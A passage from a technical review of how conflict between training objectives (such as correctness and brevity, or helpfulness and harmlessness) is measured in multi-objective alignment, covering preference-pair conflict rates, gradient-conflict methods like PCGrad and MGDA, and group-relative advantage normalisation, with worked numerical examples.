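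The conflict rate seems to be a better predictor than the correlation. It was between 0.03 and 0.23, well below chance, in the six settings where both objectives improved, and 0.77 in the setting with a clear trade-off. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore get only the eighth setting, truthfulness, wrong. The correlation was −0.16 for longer answers, which improved together with helpfulness, and 0.81 for truthfulness, which did not. But there are only eight settings, and the cut-off still needs to be tested on results that weren't already known.

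The decoding test also can't show why the scores rose. The new answers differ from the old ones in length, repetition, wording and content, and ArmoRM scored both sets. The new answers may be better, or ArmoRM may penalise repetition more than a person would. Tsoi and Dönmez say an independent evaluator would be needed to settle this. ArmoRM's training data also included both datasets, so its scores may partly reproduce biases in their labels.

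Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with only one random seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. The study also can't show that human labels predict conflict more reliably than GPT-4's, because the two datasets also differed in base model (LLaMA-2-7B for HelpSteer, Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback) and number of training steps. Any of these differences might explain why the predictions failed on one dataset.

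In a further experiment, the reward model for instruction-following was trained either only on pairs where instruction-following conflicted with helpfulness or only on pairs where it did not. At a weight of 0.1, the conflicting pairs led to a helpfulness score of 0.412 and an instruction-following score of 0.511, compared with 0.451 and 0.475 for the other pairs. This looks like an effect of conflict, but length may again explain part of the difference, since answers averaged 212 words with the conflicting pairs and 676 with the others. The two sets of pairs also differed in size.

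### Changing the share of conflicting pairs

A more direct test is to vary the amount of conflict in the data. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. The objectives were correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. For each set, they trained models at several weightings of the two objectives and plotted the Pareto front.

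As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the fronts moved towards lower scores on both datasets. This happened with both MODPO and DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and then averages their parameters. At 90% conflict, the DPO soups front came close to the scores of the model before any preference training. Replacing Alpaca-7B with a stronger base model, LLaMA-2-7B, raised the scores on both BeaverTails objectives, but conflicting data still lowered the front.

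The simplest way to combine two objectives shows why conflicting pairs might teach a model less. Suppose training minimises a weighted sum of two DPO losses, with weight w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity. On one pair, X is more correct and Y is shorter. Let p be the probability that the model's current preference implies for X being better. The combined loss is

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p),

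which is lowest at p = w. Before training, p is 0.5. With equal weights the loss is already at its minimum, so the pair teaches the model nothing. With w = 0.8, training raises p to 0.8 and no further. If both objectives preferred X, the loss would be −log p, and training would keep pushing p towards 1. (Li and colleagues write that the two losses are exact opposites on a conflicting pair. They do pull in opposite directions, but not always with equal strength.)

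This cancellation can't explain a loss at either end of a DPO-soups front, where the model has learned from only one objective's labels and there is nothing to cancel. Such a loss may come from the pairs themselves. Two objectives often agree because one answer is good and the other is poor, and they often disagree because both answers are mixed. A training set with more conflict may therefore also contain fewer clearly good answers to learn from. The HelpSteer results are also weaker evidence because Li and colleagues had only 970 training pairs after filtering out long answers.

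Reducing conflict in the data also meant that changing the weights generally made less difference to the scores, so a developer had less control over the balance between objectives. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because removing conflicting pairs makes the data less varied. Another possible explanation, based on the cancellation argument, is that when both objectives favor X over Y, no choice of weights makes the model prefer Y.

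In the original BeaverTails data, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on 54% of pairs, which is close to chance. Lee and colleagues found disagreement on 74% of pairs for the same objectives and dataset when they used reward models to judge outputs from their starting model. The conflict rate evidently depends on where the answers come from and how they are judged, so a rate from an old dataset may not apply to a new model. The model's answers also change during reinforcement learning, which changes how often the rewards disagree.

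Li and colleagues also asked whether a better answer existed for the conflicting pairs. They had models write, criticise and revise new answers, and kept only those that scored higher than both original answers on both objectives. They obtained 2,102 such answers from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails samples, and 369 from 582 HelpSteer samples. For most of these pairs, the conflict seems to have come from the particular answers in the data. But the trained models supplied the scores for this selection, and separate reward models gave less favourable results. On BeaverTails, they rated the new answers as more harmless than either original, but on average slightly less helpful than the more helpful original.

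### Large and small disagreements

A conflict rate counts every disagreement between objectives equally, whatever its size. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes two pairs of answers to a user who asks for a senator's home address. In the first pair, one answer supplies an address and the other refuses. The answer with the address scores 10.09 points higher on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. The second pair consists of two refusals that end with the same sentence. One scores 0.25 points lower on helpfulness and 2.69 points higher on harmlessness. Each pair counts as one disagreement, but only the first involves a real choice between helpfulness and harmlessness.

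Vu and colleagues call a conflict informative if it reflects a genuine trade-off, and uninformative if the two answers are of the same kind and differ mainly in phrasing. Small gaps between the two answers' scores are also more likely to be noise. In their experiments, a reward model scores both answers, and the label favours the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. For a gap of 0.25, this probability is only 56%. If they labelled each pair repeatedly, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict about 55% of the time for the two refusals and practically every time for the pair with the address.

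Human annotators can disagree for reasons other than noise. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that they may care about different objectives, have different expertise or follow different norms. Averaging their labels discards these reasons.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines preference divergence, a measure that takes into account the size of the gaps between answers. It applies to a pair of answers labelled for one objective. Reward models estimate how much higher or lower the preferred answer scores than the other on each remaining objective, and the divergence is the sum of these differences with the sign reversed. For example, if the label is for correctness and the preferred answer scores 0.6 lower on harmlessness and 0.2 higher on brevity, the divergence is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A positive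 value means that, on balance, the other objectives oppose the label.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should discard pairs with high divergence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often an automated judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. As conflict in the data rose from 10% to 30%, this win rate fell from 21.1% to 16.4% when they trained on all pairs, and from 26.1% to 24.7% when they trained only on the 30% of pairs with the lowest divergence. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse than it was before this training. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and selecting pairs by divergence worked less well without a correction for this.

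Vu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about discarding conflicting pairs. Their method chooses which pairs to label, and for which objective, by estimating how much each label would change the model. Suppose correctness favours X with probability 0.9 and brevity favours it with probability 0.1. Whatever probability the model assigns to X, it will be off by at least 0.4 for one of the objectives, so at least one label should produce a substantial update. A large update is not necessarily beneficial, but in tests of three models on three datasets, excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine cases.

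The two studies measure different things. Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat conflict mainly as a problem of data quality, merge the labels into one dataset and test overall answer quality. The merged dataset doesn't identify which objective each label represents, so contradictory labels look like errors. Vu and colleagues keep the objectives separate, use a training method designed to handle conflicting updates, and measure the average reward over the objectives. The same pair could plausibly be harmful in the first setting and useful in the second.

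The strongest evidence from Vu and colleagues comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset where score gaps are often several points. There, excluding conflict caused the largest losses for two of the three models. The losses were smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, where the labels may have contained very little information. The reward model for those two datasets gives scores roughly between 0 and 1, and the largest gap on any objective in their printed HelpSteer example is 0.047. If they applied their labelling rule to these scores as described, a label for that gap would favour the higher-scoring answer only 51% of the time.

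## Do conflicting gradients reveal conflicting objectives?

Each objective has its own gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises its return fastest. Opposing gradients for two objectives, such as correctness and brevity, do not prove that the objectives themselves conflict. The gradients can oppose each other even when a training step improves both objectives, or when a single policy could do well on both.

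### Angle and length

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. The cosine is the dot product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The definition is for losses, which training lowers, but it works equally well for returns, which training raises, because changing the sign of both gradients does not change the cosine.

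Suppose the correctness and brevity gradients both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6. With equal weights, training takes a step along their sum. For a small step, the change in each objective is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with that sum. This is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for both objectives, so both improve, although each would improve faster if training used only its gradient.

Now suppose the brevity gradient is three times as long, perhaps because the brevity reward uses a larger scale. Correctness changes by 1 + 3 × (−0.6) = −0.8, while brevity changes by 9 − 1.8 = 7.2. The angle is the same as before, but correctness falls. With a cosine of −0.6, correctness falls whenever the brevity gradient is more than 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as long as the correctness gradient. The angle alone therefore can't show whether an objective will fall.

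Yu and colleagues measure the difference in length by the gradient magnitude similarity,

2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²),

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. For lengths of 1 and 3 it is 0.6.

They add curvature as a third condition, because a gradient predicts the effect of a step accurately only if the step is small. Suppose that in the equal-length case a step of size t changes each objective by 0.4t − 4t². A step of 0.05 improves each objective by 0.01, a step of 0.1 leaves it unchanged, and a step of 0.2 worsens it by 0.08, although the gradients predicted an improvement each time.

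Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients are harmful only when opposed directions, unequal lengths and high curvature coincide. By harm they mean a worse total over all tasks. In the example with unequal lengths, the total still rises by 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4, which is fine for a developer who cares only about the total. Curvature can turn that gain into a loss, because the dominant objective then improves by less than its gradient suggests and the other one falls by more. Even without curvature, the 0.8 fall in correctness is a problem for a developer who cares about correctness in its own right.

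### Projecting the conflict away

Yu and colleagues' remedy is called projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad). If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, replacing g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and treating g₂ in the same way. It then adds up the results. In the example with unequal lengths, correctness now gains 0.64 instead of losing 0.8, and brevity gains 5.76 instead of 7.2. (That the total is still 6.4 is a coincidence of these numbers.) Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

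The main reinforcement learning test used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one, while a network trained with ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty.

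Yu and colleagues checked whether their three conditions occur in practice during the first 100 iterations of training on two of the robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout. Until the PCGrad agent began to learn the button task, conflicting gradients usually also differed enough in length to meet the condition in one of the paper's theorems. After that, they met it less often. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the three conditions had been hindering the agent's learning. But the learning may itself have caused the decline, and the evidence comes from only two tasks.

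The Meta-World results illustrate why opposed gradients don't imply opposed objectives. An arm that can press a button can also reach for a point, and the policy's input specifies the task, so the tasks don't require a trade-off. Their gradients conflicted because both tasks were changing the same parameters of a half-trained network. Correctness and brevity, by contrast, can require a trade-off because both apply to the same answer.

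### Can any step improve every objective?

When the longer brevity gradient made correctness fall, the developers could have cut the weight on brevity to a third, and both objectives would have improved again. Knowing whether any weighting gives a step that improves every objective is more useful than knowing whether two gradients conflict. Developers can check this with the minimum-norm measure for any number of objectives.

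A convex combination of the gradients gᵢ is a weighted sum Σ wᵢgᵢ whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Let d be the shortest such combination. Then d is zero exactly when the policy is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small parameter change improves every objective to first order.

Suppose first that d is not zero. Moving a small fraction t of the way from d towards any one gradient gᵢ gives another convex combination, which cannot be shorter than d. Its squared length is

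‖d‖² + 2t d·(gᵢ − d) + t²‖gᵢ − d‖².

When t is very small, the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative. Hence d·gᵢ ≥ ‖d‖² > 0 for every gradient gᵢ, so a small step along d improves every objective, and the policy is not Pareto stationary.

If d is zero, the weighted sum Σ wᵢ(gᵢ·v) is also zero for any step v. Since the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the terms gᵢ·v can't all be positive, so no step improves every objective to first order.

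For the two gradients of length 1, d weights them equally and has a length of 0.45. For the gradients of lengths 1 and 3, d gives correctness a weight of 0.79 and brevity a weight of 0.21. It then has a length of 0.65 and improves each objective by 0.42. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, trains by following d.

With two objectives, d is zero only if the gradients are exactly opposed or one of them is zero. With more objectives, d can be zero even if every pair conflicts only mildly. For example, eleven gradients of equal length sum to zero if every pair has a cosine of −0.1, so no small step improves all eleven objectives.

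A short d can also occur without conflict. If every sampled answer gets the same harmlessness score, the estimated harmlessness gradient is zero, and so is d, even though harmlessness doesn't conflict with any other objective. Because d can never be longer than the shortest gradient, merely dividing one of the rewards by a hundred also shortens it. It is therefore best to check the individual gradients before interpreting a short d as conflict.

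Pareto stationarity is also a local property, so a better policy may lie some distance away. But policies on the Pareto front are normally stationary too, so two objectives that trade off should have almost exactly opposed gradients once training reaches the front. Strong gradient conflict may therefore mean that training has gone well.

### Counting conflicting pairs

The conflict ratio, the share of sampled gradient pairs with a negative dot product, is a cruder measure than the minimum norm. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) uses this ratio to control training while it runs. In the paper's main task, a wheeled robot has to find scattered objects, limit its exposure and explore the area.

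Their method, PASTA, combines the objectives with a formula whose behaviour depends on a smoothness parameter μ. When μ is large, the formula is close to a weighted sum. When μ is small, it concentrates on whichever objective is furthest from its ideal value after weighting, which lets training reach policies that a weighted sum would miss but also makes it less stable. PASTA lowers μ over the course of training. If the conflict ratio κ rises above a threshold τ, it raises μ again by a fraction

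(κ − τ) / (1 − τ)

of the distance to its maximum. It then smooths the result, so that μ doesn't jump about.

Three objectives make three pairs. With the paper's threshold of 0.4, one conflicting pair has no effect, two give a fraction of 0.44, and three give 1. The ratio doesn't depend on how strong each conflict is, so a cosine of −0.01 counts as much as one of −0.99. As with preference pairs, unrelated objectives would conflict about half the time, which is above the threshold.

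Murillo-González and colleagues scored each method by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns its policies dominate. PASTA scored 0.291, averaged over eight weight settings with five training runs each, and the best baseline scored 0.200. But the conflict ratio doesn't seem to be the reason for PASTA's higher score. When they removed only the conflict ratio from the controller, hypervolume was 0.295. Keeping μ fixed at 5 gave 0.290. Removing PCGrad, which PASTA also uses, lowered hypervolume to 0.187.

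They argue that the conflict signal makes the method more robust, because full PASTA had the highest average hypervolume in four of the eight weight settings, against three for the version without the signal. On another summary of robustness, the version without the signal did slightly better (0.944 against 0.935). These results are good evidence for PCGrad as part of this method, but they give little reason to think that the conflict ratio measures anything the controller needed.

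### Does gradient conflict predict performance?

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested whether gradient conflict explains why joint training sometimes goes badly. They usually studied multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. Most of this work was in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, and most of the networks processed images. The networks were small by current standards.

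Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, ran the most direct test. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, into 20 classification tasks, such as telling kinds of fish apart. They trained each of three target tasks together with randomly chosen sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. At every epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks.

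A lower cosine went with several signs of worse training, including a sharper loss surface, where small parameter changes raise the loss more, and greater disagreement among the gradients of individual examples. But the cosine had almost no correlation with the target task's accuracy on new images. For the fish task, the set of companion tasks with the lowest cosine produced the highest accuracy.

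Some of the low cosines in this result may reflect a large number of tasks rather than opposition between them. If K task gradients have the same length and are at right angles to one another, none of them conflict, yet the cosine between each one and the combined gradient is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Comparing a gradient with the combined one does have an advantage over comparing pairs, because the cosine is negative exactly when a small step along the combined gradient would make the target task worse. In the earlier example, the cosine is 0.45 when the lengths are equal and −0.32 when the brevity gradient is three times as long.

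Another experiment by Mueller and colleagues suggests why the training signs failed to predict accuracy. They split a dataset of clothing images in two and trained on one half together with the other, whose labels were either correct or shuffled. Adding the second half raised test accuracy when its labels were correct and lowered it when they were shuffled. Both differences appeared within a few epochs when compared at the same training loss. The harm therefore came from what the network had learned, not from a failure to reduce the loss, which is the problem gradient conflict would most obviously cause.

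Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tracked the share of conflicting gradient pairs during training. On CelebA, where a network has to recognise 40 attributes of faces, conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. Models with a very high share of conflicts typically performed poorly, for example early in training, but lower shares had little relationship with performance.

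The late rise has at least two possible explanations, neither of which would mean that something had gone wrong. The network may have been approaching a point where no step improves every task. Or the true gradients may have become so small that random variation between batches dominated them, which would push the share of conflicts towards one half.

Royer and colleagues also varied the network and the training settings. Larger networks generally gained more from joint training, but size had little effect on how often gradients conflicted. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, the variance in conflict frequency was about 27 times as large across learning rates as across network widths. A developer could therefore change the measured conflict considerably by changing the learning rate while keeping the tasks the same.

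The measure did correctly identify an outlier in one case, on DomainNet, a dataset with six styles of image. The crude line drawings of the "quickdraw" domain stood out for their gradient conflicts with the other domains, and they were also the outlier in how well joint training worked. Comparing pairs of objectives may be useful for finding one that fits badly with all the others, even if it can't rank the rest.

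### Does removing the conflict help?

If gradient conflict were a major cause of poor results, methods that remove it should do better than simply adding up the losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested such methods in supervised and reinforcement learning and found that they did not consistently do better. The plain sum performed about as well when combined with standard techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting. Some of the large gains that Yu and colleagues reported may therefore reflect a baseline that lacked these techniques.

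Royer and colleagues got similar results in supervised learning. On CelebA, average accuracy was 91.18% with PCGrad and 91.23% with equal weights. On DomainNet, PCGrad did clearly worse, at 42.8% against 46.8% for a small network, and a search for better weights raised accuracy to 48.0%. (Royer and colleagues note that PCGrad was not designed for learning one task across several kinds of image.)

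*Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on two datasets. The tasks included labelling the parts of an image, finding edges and estimating the orientation of surfaces. The table shows the average percentage change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are both image networks, and ResNet-50 is the larger.

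| Method | NYUD-v2, ResNet-18 | PASCAL-Context, ResNet-18 | NYUD-v2, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.93 | −4.04 | −0.22 |
| PCGrad | −2.90 | −3.41 | +0.67 |
| MGDA | −2.85 | −7.19 | +0.21 |
| GradNorm | −1.95 | −3.38 | +0.58 |
| Best weights from a search | −0.15 | −2.64 | +0.60 |

PCGrad made almost no difference in the first column, helped a little in the second, and was the best of these five methods in the third. MGDA, which always follows the minimum-norm direction, did very badly on PASCAL-Context. Improving every task at each step evidently doesn't guarantee a good network. One likely reason is that d can't be longer than the shortest gradient, so one task with a small gradient can slow down all the others.

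These results don't prove that gradient conflict is harmless, because a method can fail even if the theory behind it is right. Mueller and colleagues found that on the four CIFAR-100 tasks where PCGrad significantly changed accuracy, it led to a higher minimum training loss but a flatter loss surface, whether accuracy rose or fell. PCGrad's effect on accuracy therefore doesn't seem to come from making a task's loss easier to minimise.

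### Length may matter more than angle

Guo and colleagues conclude that imbalance, where joint training leaves some tasks worse off than separate training would, is strongly correlated with the lengths of the tasks' gradients and not with the angle between them. When they scaled each loss according to the length of its gradient, the model performed about as well as it did after a compute-intensive search for the best weights. This fits the arithmetic, in which a cosine of −0.6 did no damage until one gradient became much longer than the other. GradNorm, an earlier method that balances gradient lengths, provides less clear support. It beat PCGrad by about one point in the first column of the table and roughly equalled it in the other two. All this evidence comes from supervised image tasks.

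Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view by a different method in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*. They tested whether gradients for different tasks conflict more than gradients for the same task. They compared the gradients of two tasks, such as labelling objects and estimating depth, on a single image, and the gradients of a single task on two images. If conflict were specific to having several tasks, the cosines between gradients should have been clearly lower in the first comparison.

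The cosines between tasks did not consistently vary more or less than those between images. They varied less on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but mostly more on CelebA. In every setting, however, gradients differed more in length between tasks than between images.

A negative cosine between the gradients for correctness and brevity is weak evidence of conflict without a baseline, because gradients for the same objective can also oppose each other. For example, the gradient for correctness on a chemistry question may oppose the one for correctness on a history question. The comparison by Elich and colleagues is rough, as they acknowledge, because it uses single images. Real updates average over many examples, which cancels much of the disagreement within a task but leaves any consistent opposition between tasks.

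### Batches, layers and parameters

Training estimates policy gradients from a limited number of sampled outputs, and the resulting noise can hide a strong conflict. Suppose two true gradients have a cosine of −0.6, and each estimate adds independent noise whose squared length is nine times that of the true gradient. The noise makes both estimates about √10 times as long but on average leaves their dot product unchanged, so the measured cosine is only about −0.06.

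To correct for this, a developer can estimate the same gradient twice, on separate batches, and compute the cosine between the two estimates, which here would be about 0.1. Dividing −0.06 by 0.1 recovers the true value of −0.6. It is simpler to average the gradients over more data before computing the cosine. Mueller and colleagues instead averaged the cosines from 200 batches, which makes the figure steadier but does not remove the distortion that noise causes within each batch.

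Noise can also exaggerate conflict if both gradients come from the same outputs. In the extreme case, a language model writes two answers, X and Y, to a single prompt. In group-relative training, X's advantage on correctness is half the gap between the two scores, and Y's is the same amount with the opposite sign. The correctness and brevity gradients are therefore both multiples of ∇log π(X) − ∇log π(Y). Their cosine is 1 if both rewards favour the same answer and −1 if they favour different answers, whatever the angle between the true gradients. The cosine then gives the same information as the preference-pair comparison. Larger batches reduce the effect.

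The result also depends on which parameters the calculation includes. Suppose that in one layer of a network both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.8, and in another both have length 3 and a cosine of 0.2. Over the two layers together, the dot product is −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 and each squared length is 1 + 9 = 10, so the cosine is 0.1. This slightly positive value hides the strong conflict in the first layer. Royer and colleagues found that conflicts behave differently from layer to layer.

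Parameters that serve only one task add to the length of that task's gradient but nothing to its dot product with another task's gradient. This pulls the cosine towards zero, so researchers usually leave these parameters out. Even then, the cosines can depend on the network's design. Elich and colleagues compared two networks with about the same number of shared parameters, and the cosines varied less in the one with more task-specific parameters. In reinforcement learning, many agents have a critic, a second network that predicts returns. Opposed gradients in the critic mean that two predictions need different corrections, which is not the same as a trade-off between the returns.

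The sign of the cosine can even change when the policy and the objectives don't. For example, a model with two parameters might have a correctness gradient of (1, 1) and a brevity gradient of (1, −0.5), which gives a dot product of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.32. If we rescale the second parameter so that one unit has the effect that two units had before, the model still computes the same outputs, but the gradients become (1, 2) and (1, −1), with a dot product of −1 and a cosine of −0.32. Pareto stationarity doesn't have this weakness, because if a weighted sum of the gradients is zero in one version of the model, the same weighted sum is zero in the other.

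For the same reason, the cosine between raw gradients may not describe the step that training takes. Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's update according to its past gradients. Elich and colleagues repeated a two-parameter test problem on which simply summing the losses had appeared to get stuck. When they used Adam with a higher learning rate, summing reached the best solution, often sooner than methods designed to handle conflict.

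### Forecasting a single step

Supporters of gradient conflict as a measure can fairly object that most of these studies were too demanding a test of it. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the current parameters. Accuracy on new images after thousands of updates depends on where those updates lead and how well the network generalises, so a measure could fail to predict that accuracy and still correctly show which objective the next step will hurt. The theorem in which Yu and colleagues set out their three conditions is also about a single update.

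The dot product of an objective's gradient with the actual parameter change, including the optimiser's rescaling, predicts a training step's effect on that objective better than the cosine between two gradients does. It accounts for the lengths, the weights and all the other objectives, not just the angle. A developer can check the prediction immediately by measuring the objective before and after the step. If the prediction is often wrong, the step is too large for the curvature or the gradient estimate is too noisy. The drawback is that each objective needs its own gradient calculation and the memory to store the result, which is a serious burden for a large model.

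Such forecasts could help a developer reduce a weight or shorten a step before an objective gets much worse. A series of forecast declines in correctness would also show when in training correctness began to suffer. It would not show that the decline was necessary, because different weights or a different training path might have avoided it. In language models, one objective can also deteriorate during joint training even when gradient conflict is weak.

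## Do the rewards of sampled outputs show which objective will lose?

Group-relative training scores every sampled answer on every objective, so a developer can look for conflict in those scores without computing extra gradients. The scores directly show how often an answer does well on one objective and poorly on another. Predicting from them which objective will get worse is harder, and the main theory for doing so has had mixed results.

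### Counting conflicts within a group

A sampled answer can score above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures conflict as the share of sampled answers for which this happens, called the advantage-sign conflict rate. A score exactly at the average does not count as conflicting with any other score.

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares the answers in a group two at a time. Its pairwise conflict rate is the share of pairs in which neither answer Pareto-dominates the other, excluding pairs with identical scores. It resembles the preference-pair conflict rate, but it uses answers from the model being trained, and a pair that ties on just one reward counts as agreement.

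Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and each answer gets one score from 0 to 4 for correctness and another for brevity. Both scores average 2. The table gives the advantages before division by the standard deviation, which is the same for both rewards in this example.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Correctness advantage | Brevity advantage | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
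| W | 4 | 3 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| X | 3 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

X and Y each have one positive and one negative advantage, so the advantage-sign conflict rate is 2/4 = 0.5. Of the six pairs, only W-Y and X-Y involve a trade-off. In the other four, one answer is better on both rewards, so the pairwise conflict rate is 2/6, or about 0.33.

As with preference pairs, two unrelated rewards would give a rate near 0.5, and adding rewards tends to raise it. On the same task, Liu, Liu and colleagues found a higher advantage-sign rate early in training with three rewards than with two.

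### Should training discard conflicting answers?

X has a clear strength and a clear weakness, but its two advantages cancel, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Liu, Liu and colleagues regard such cancellation as a waste of training signal. Their method, GD²PO, discards every answer whose advantages have opposite signs. A softer version keeps an answer if

|sum of its advantages| / sum of their absolute values

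exceeds a threshold. This ratio is 1 for W and Z, 0 for X and 0.33 for Y, so at the thresholds they used, 0.5 and 0.8, it discards the same two answers as the strict version. Discarding X makes little difference, since its combined advantage was already zero. The filter matters more for answers like Y, which training would otherwise encourage for being short even though it is mostly wrong.

They tested the method on tool calling, where a model calls a software tool and must choose the right tool and inputs. One reward was for correct calls and the other was for longer reasoning. On three models, strict filtering raised accuracy, averaged over five runs, by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the best method without a filter. The filtered runs had standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.0 points, so the gains could be due to chance. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were more consistent.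 With Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, strict filtering improved both scores on all three test sets.

A successful filter shows that conflicting answers are poor training material, but not that a high conflict rate predicts a decline in either objective.

Xu and colleagues also question whether the labels are reliable. If Y had scored 0 for brevity, the group's average would have been 1, so X would have been exactly average on brevity and no longer counted as conflicting, although X itself hadn't changed. To measure how often this happens, they kept a set of answers fixed and enlarged their groups from four answers to 64. The label changed in 16% of comparisons with two rewards and 27% with three. When they compared the same answer with two different sets of answers, the labels differed 9% of the time with two rewards and 16% with three in groups of four, but only 5% and 6%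 in groups of 64. A pair's label can't change in this way because it depends only on the pair's two answers.

They also found that the filter discards useful information. With two rewards, 23% of the discarded answers matched the reference tool calls exactly, and 88% either dominated or were dominated by at least one other answer in their group. In the example, the filter discards X, although X is better than Z and worse than W on both rewards. Their method, GPDPO, keeps the filter but also trains the model to prefer the dominating answer in such pairs. This raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.0% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 64.7% to 66.0% on Qwen3-4B. These gains are 15 and 8 questions out of 597, and each comes from a single selected run.

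The 88% figure also makes the discarded answers look more informative than they are. In a count of dominance relations that involved a discarded answer, most had a tie on one of the two rewards. More than half were between equally correct answers, one of which contained more reasoning.

### What a summed reward hides

A developer can calculate these rates only if the rewards are still separate. Many training runs add the rewards together and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this erases differences between combinations of rewards. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer earns 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. The table shows the second answer's advantage; the first answer's has the opposite sign.

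| First answer | Second answer | Totals | Normalise the total | Normalise each reward, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the same result unless the totals tie. An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than an answer that earns only one. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which doubles the credit in the second row. It then normalises the combined advantages over the whole batch to keep their size stable.

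Separate normalisation doesn't help in the last row, because each answer is better on one reward and the advantages cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues give a similar case with three answers, which score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. The second reward is exactly 1 minus the first, so with equal weights each answer's advantages add up to zero. They write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights that is true only for each reward separately. A developer who records only the combined advantage can't distinguish complete conflict from a group of identical answers.

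Their experiments suggest that the order of these two operations can affect how severe a trade-off appears. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Whether they normalised the total or each reward, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered with the summed reward but began to fall again after about 400 steps, whereas it kept rising with GDPO. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model's accuracy was 29.8%, and 91.5% of its answers were too long. Training on the summed reward cut that share to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO cut it to 6.5% with an accuracy of 29.4%, so most of the accuracy lost with the summed reward was avoidable.

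Changing the weights was less effective. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and halved the weight on length, the share of overlong answers barely changed, because the length reward was so much easier to earn. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME accuracy from 55.4% before training to 57.7% and cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 12.3%. With the original length reward, accuracy had been 53.1% after training. The apparent conflict between accuracy and length therefore depended partly on how they had written the length reward.

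### The covariance law

To forecast which objective will rise or fall, a measure has to take into account how the combined score varies among the answers a model actually gives. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive such a measure. Let p(y) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to a prompt, and let s(y) be that answer's combined score. They treat a training step as the choice of a new distribution q that maximises

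E_q[s] − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p).

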